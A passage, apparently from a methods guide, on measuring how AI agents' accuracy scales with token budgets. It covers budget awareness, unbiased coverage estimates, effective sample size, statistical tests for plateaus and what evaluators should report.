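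Prices go out of date quickly, so an evaluator should date them and publish token counts alongside them. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) dates its price table 24 September 2026 and states that the table excludes input tokens, discounts and tool fees. With separate counts for each kind of token, anyone can recalculate an old result at new prices. New prices can change which system is the better buy. Systems A and B in the last section were equally accurate at $100 per problem. If B became ten times cheaper and A's price stayed the same, they would be equally accurate at about $3 per problem.

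### Stopping a long run early or starting with a small budget

The way to measure an agent's curve with the least compute is to run the agent once with a large budget and record what it had achieved at each point. Greenblatt's objection to METR's curves applies here, because the agent might have done better with a small budget if it had planned for one. The alternative is to start a new run for each budget and tell the agent its limit.

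There is little evidence on how much telling an agent its budget matters. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 136 buggy Python programs, with four runs per program in each condition. In one condition, the agent had the same limit as in the others but received an irrelevant sentence instead of its budget.

| Condition | Runs that fixed the program | Tokens per run |
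|---|---|---|
| No working limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| 1,532-token limit, no message | 53.5% | 630 |
| Same limit, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Same limit, agent told its budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Knowledge of the budget probably didn't cause the apparent 4.4-point gain from announcing it compared with saying nothing, because the irrelevant sentence helped by 2.8 points more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two messages runs from 6.2 points in favour of the irrelevant sentence to 0.7 in favour of the announcement.

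The limit allowed only about two attempts, which left the agent almost nothing to plan, so the result is weak evidence about agents with millions of tokens. Failed runs can also distort an average. A quarter of the runs without a working limit reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs used nearly all the tokens in the first row.

Awareness of the budget seems to matter more when budgets are larger. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 tool calls or 100, and its accuracy barely changed. Agents that tracked their budget changed strategy and did better. If accuracy were plotted against the limit, the curve for an agent that doesn't track its budget would level off, even though the agent had used almost none of the extra budget. Evaluators should therefore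 record actual use as well as the limit.

An agent that knows its budget may still plan badly. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents more often underestimated than overestimated the additional budget a task would need.

### More samples or more problems

An evaluator can estimate the whole coverage curve up to *N* samples by drawing *N* samples once and applying the unbiased formula given earlier, which uses the share of possible sets of *k* samples that include a correct one. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *C*/*N*)*ᵏ*, where *C* is the number of correct samples, gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time, its true coverage with two samples is 75%, but an evaluator who draws just two samples and uses the simpler formula will get 62.5% on average.

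| Correct samples | Probability | Tempting formula | Unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 75% |

The unbiased formula averages over all the ways to choose *k* of the *N* independent samples. This works because each choice is itself a set of *k* independent samples.

Extra samples help much less when the aim is to estimate a model's average accuracy on a type of problem. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, simply because some problems are easier than others. If *ρ* is the correlation between them, *n* attempts at each problem are worth only

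$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts, each at a new problem. However large *n* gets, this never exceeds 1/*ρ*. Bay and Yearick, who take the formula from survey statistics, calculated *ρ* for the samples from *Large Language Monkeys*. It was between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH, so 10,000 attempts per problem were worth about two. This doesn't contradict the near-zero correlation reported earlier, which measured whether repeated sessions on one fixed problem differed by more than chance.

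For example, suppose a model has an average accuracy of 50% and *ρ* is 0.5. With 100 problems and one attempt at each, the standard error is 5 points. With 10,000 attempts at each, a million in total, it falls to 3.5 points. Using 200 problems with one attempt each would give the same precision.

More problems are therefore usually the better purchase, unless they are expensive to write. If preparing a problem costs $c_p$ and one attempt costs $c_a$, the best number of attempts per problem is

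$$n=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

When *ρ* is 0.5 and a problem costs 25 times as much as an attempt, this gives five attempts per problem. Repeated attempts are also more useful for comparing two budgets on the same problems, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

### Three tests for a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues use a cutoff of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens to decide whether a curve is still growing. This equals 0.3 points over the last doubling before the cap. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is 1.5 runs, so the curve counts as still growing if two runs first succeed in the second half of the budget. With the 12 FrontierMath tasks, one such run is enough. The test doesn't include a margin of error, so its result for a single model can easily be due to chance.

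Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, instead look at the gain from one more sample. They model performance as $F_{\max}[1-(1-p)^N]$, where $F_{\max}$ is the highest achievable level. The plateau starts where the next sample adds less than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$:

$$N^*=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\!\big(\varepsilon/(F_{\max}\,p)\big)}{\ln(1-p)}\right\rceil.$$

With $F_{\max}=0.9$ and $p=0.3$, the plateau starts at 10 samples for a threshold of one point and at 16 for a threshold of 0.1 points.

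The formula treats every problem as equally difficult, so it works badly for a whole benchmark. In the earlier example with varied difficulty, each sample after the 12th adds less than one point of coverage. Coverage is 58% with 12 samples but reaches 94% with 10,000.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to each MATH-500 problem separately, using two small models and up to 32 samples. For parallel sampling, the predicted and observed plateaus had correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because each problem's *p* was estimated from the same 32 samples. For repeated revision of one answer, their published estimate of *p* wrongly gives higher success rates to problems that took longer to solve. A problem first solved in round *k* gets a rate of *k*/32, so one solved in the first round gets the lowest rate and one solved in the last round gets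 100%. The standard estimate is 1/*k*.

The third test includes a margin of error. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, start a new run at each budget and make the agent continue until it reaches that budget. They then compare each task's result at one budget with its result at the next. If $\bar d$ is the average gain and $\hat\sigma$ its standard error, the lower confidence bound is

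$$\bar d-z\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}},$$

where *n* is the number of tasks tested, *N* is the number in the full collection, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. They estimate $\hat\sigma$ by repeatedly drawing new sets of *n* results from the ones they have. The plateau starts after the last step whose lower bound is above zero.

They demonstrated the test with Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks, running each task once at every budget. Gains were significant at each step from 64,000 tokens up to 112,000. From 112,000 to 128,000, the lower bound on the gain was −4.5 points, so they placed the plateau at 112,000. These budgets are the length of the history the agent reads at its next step, and the total tokens it processes over the run can be much larger.

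### Why an undetected gain is not a plateau

A lower bound below zero means only that the data don't rule out a gain of zero. If a fifth of the 189 tasks changed from wrong to right or right to wrong between the two budgets, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the test would usually miss a true gain of 3 points.

The last step was also very small, an increase of 14% from 112,000 tokens to 128,000. On a log-linear curve that gains ten points per tenfold increase in tokens, that step would add about 0.6 points, which this test could hardly ever detect.

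Li and colleagues state that more closely spaced budgets locate the plateau more precisely. With a fixed number of tasks, closer spacing also makes each gain smaller and harder to detect, so a steadily rising curve can appear to have no significant gain at any step. Testing more steps also makes a false gain more likely, so Li and colleagues recommend in their appendix a stricter threshold for each step.

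To show that a curve is flat, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the gain. They first choose the smallest gain that would matter, such as one point for a doubling of the budget. The curve counts as flat over that range only if the upper confidence bound on the gain is below one point. If a fifth of the tasks change outcome between budgets and the measured gain is zero, the evaluator needs about 5,400 tasks, each run once per budget. Most agent benchmarks are much smaller, so their data often can't distinguish a plateau from slow growth.

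### What to report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, describing the test conditions, and comparing generations of models over the same range of budgets. For others to interpret or recalculate the curve, a report should state:

- the number of tokens of each kind, the prices and their date, and the waiting time and hardware;
- whether the cost includes verifiers, tools, retries and failed runs;
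- whether each point comes from a new run or from an earlier stage of a longer one, what the agent knew about its budget, and how much it actually spent;
- which submission counts, what feedback the agent received, and whether the evaluator chose the settings on separate problems;
- the number of problems, the number of runs per problem, and a margin of error that reflects both;
- for any claimed plateau, the range of budgets, the smallest gain that would matter, and the upper bound on the gain.
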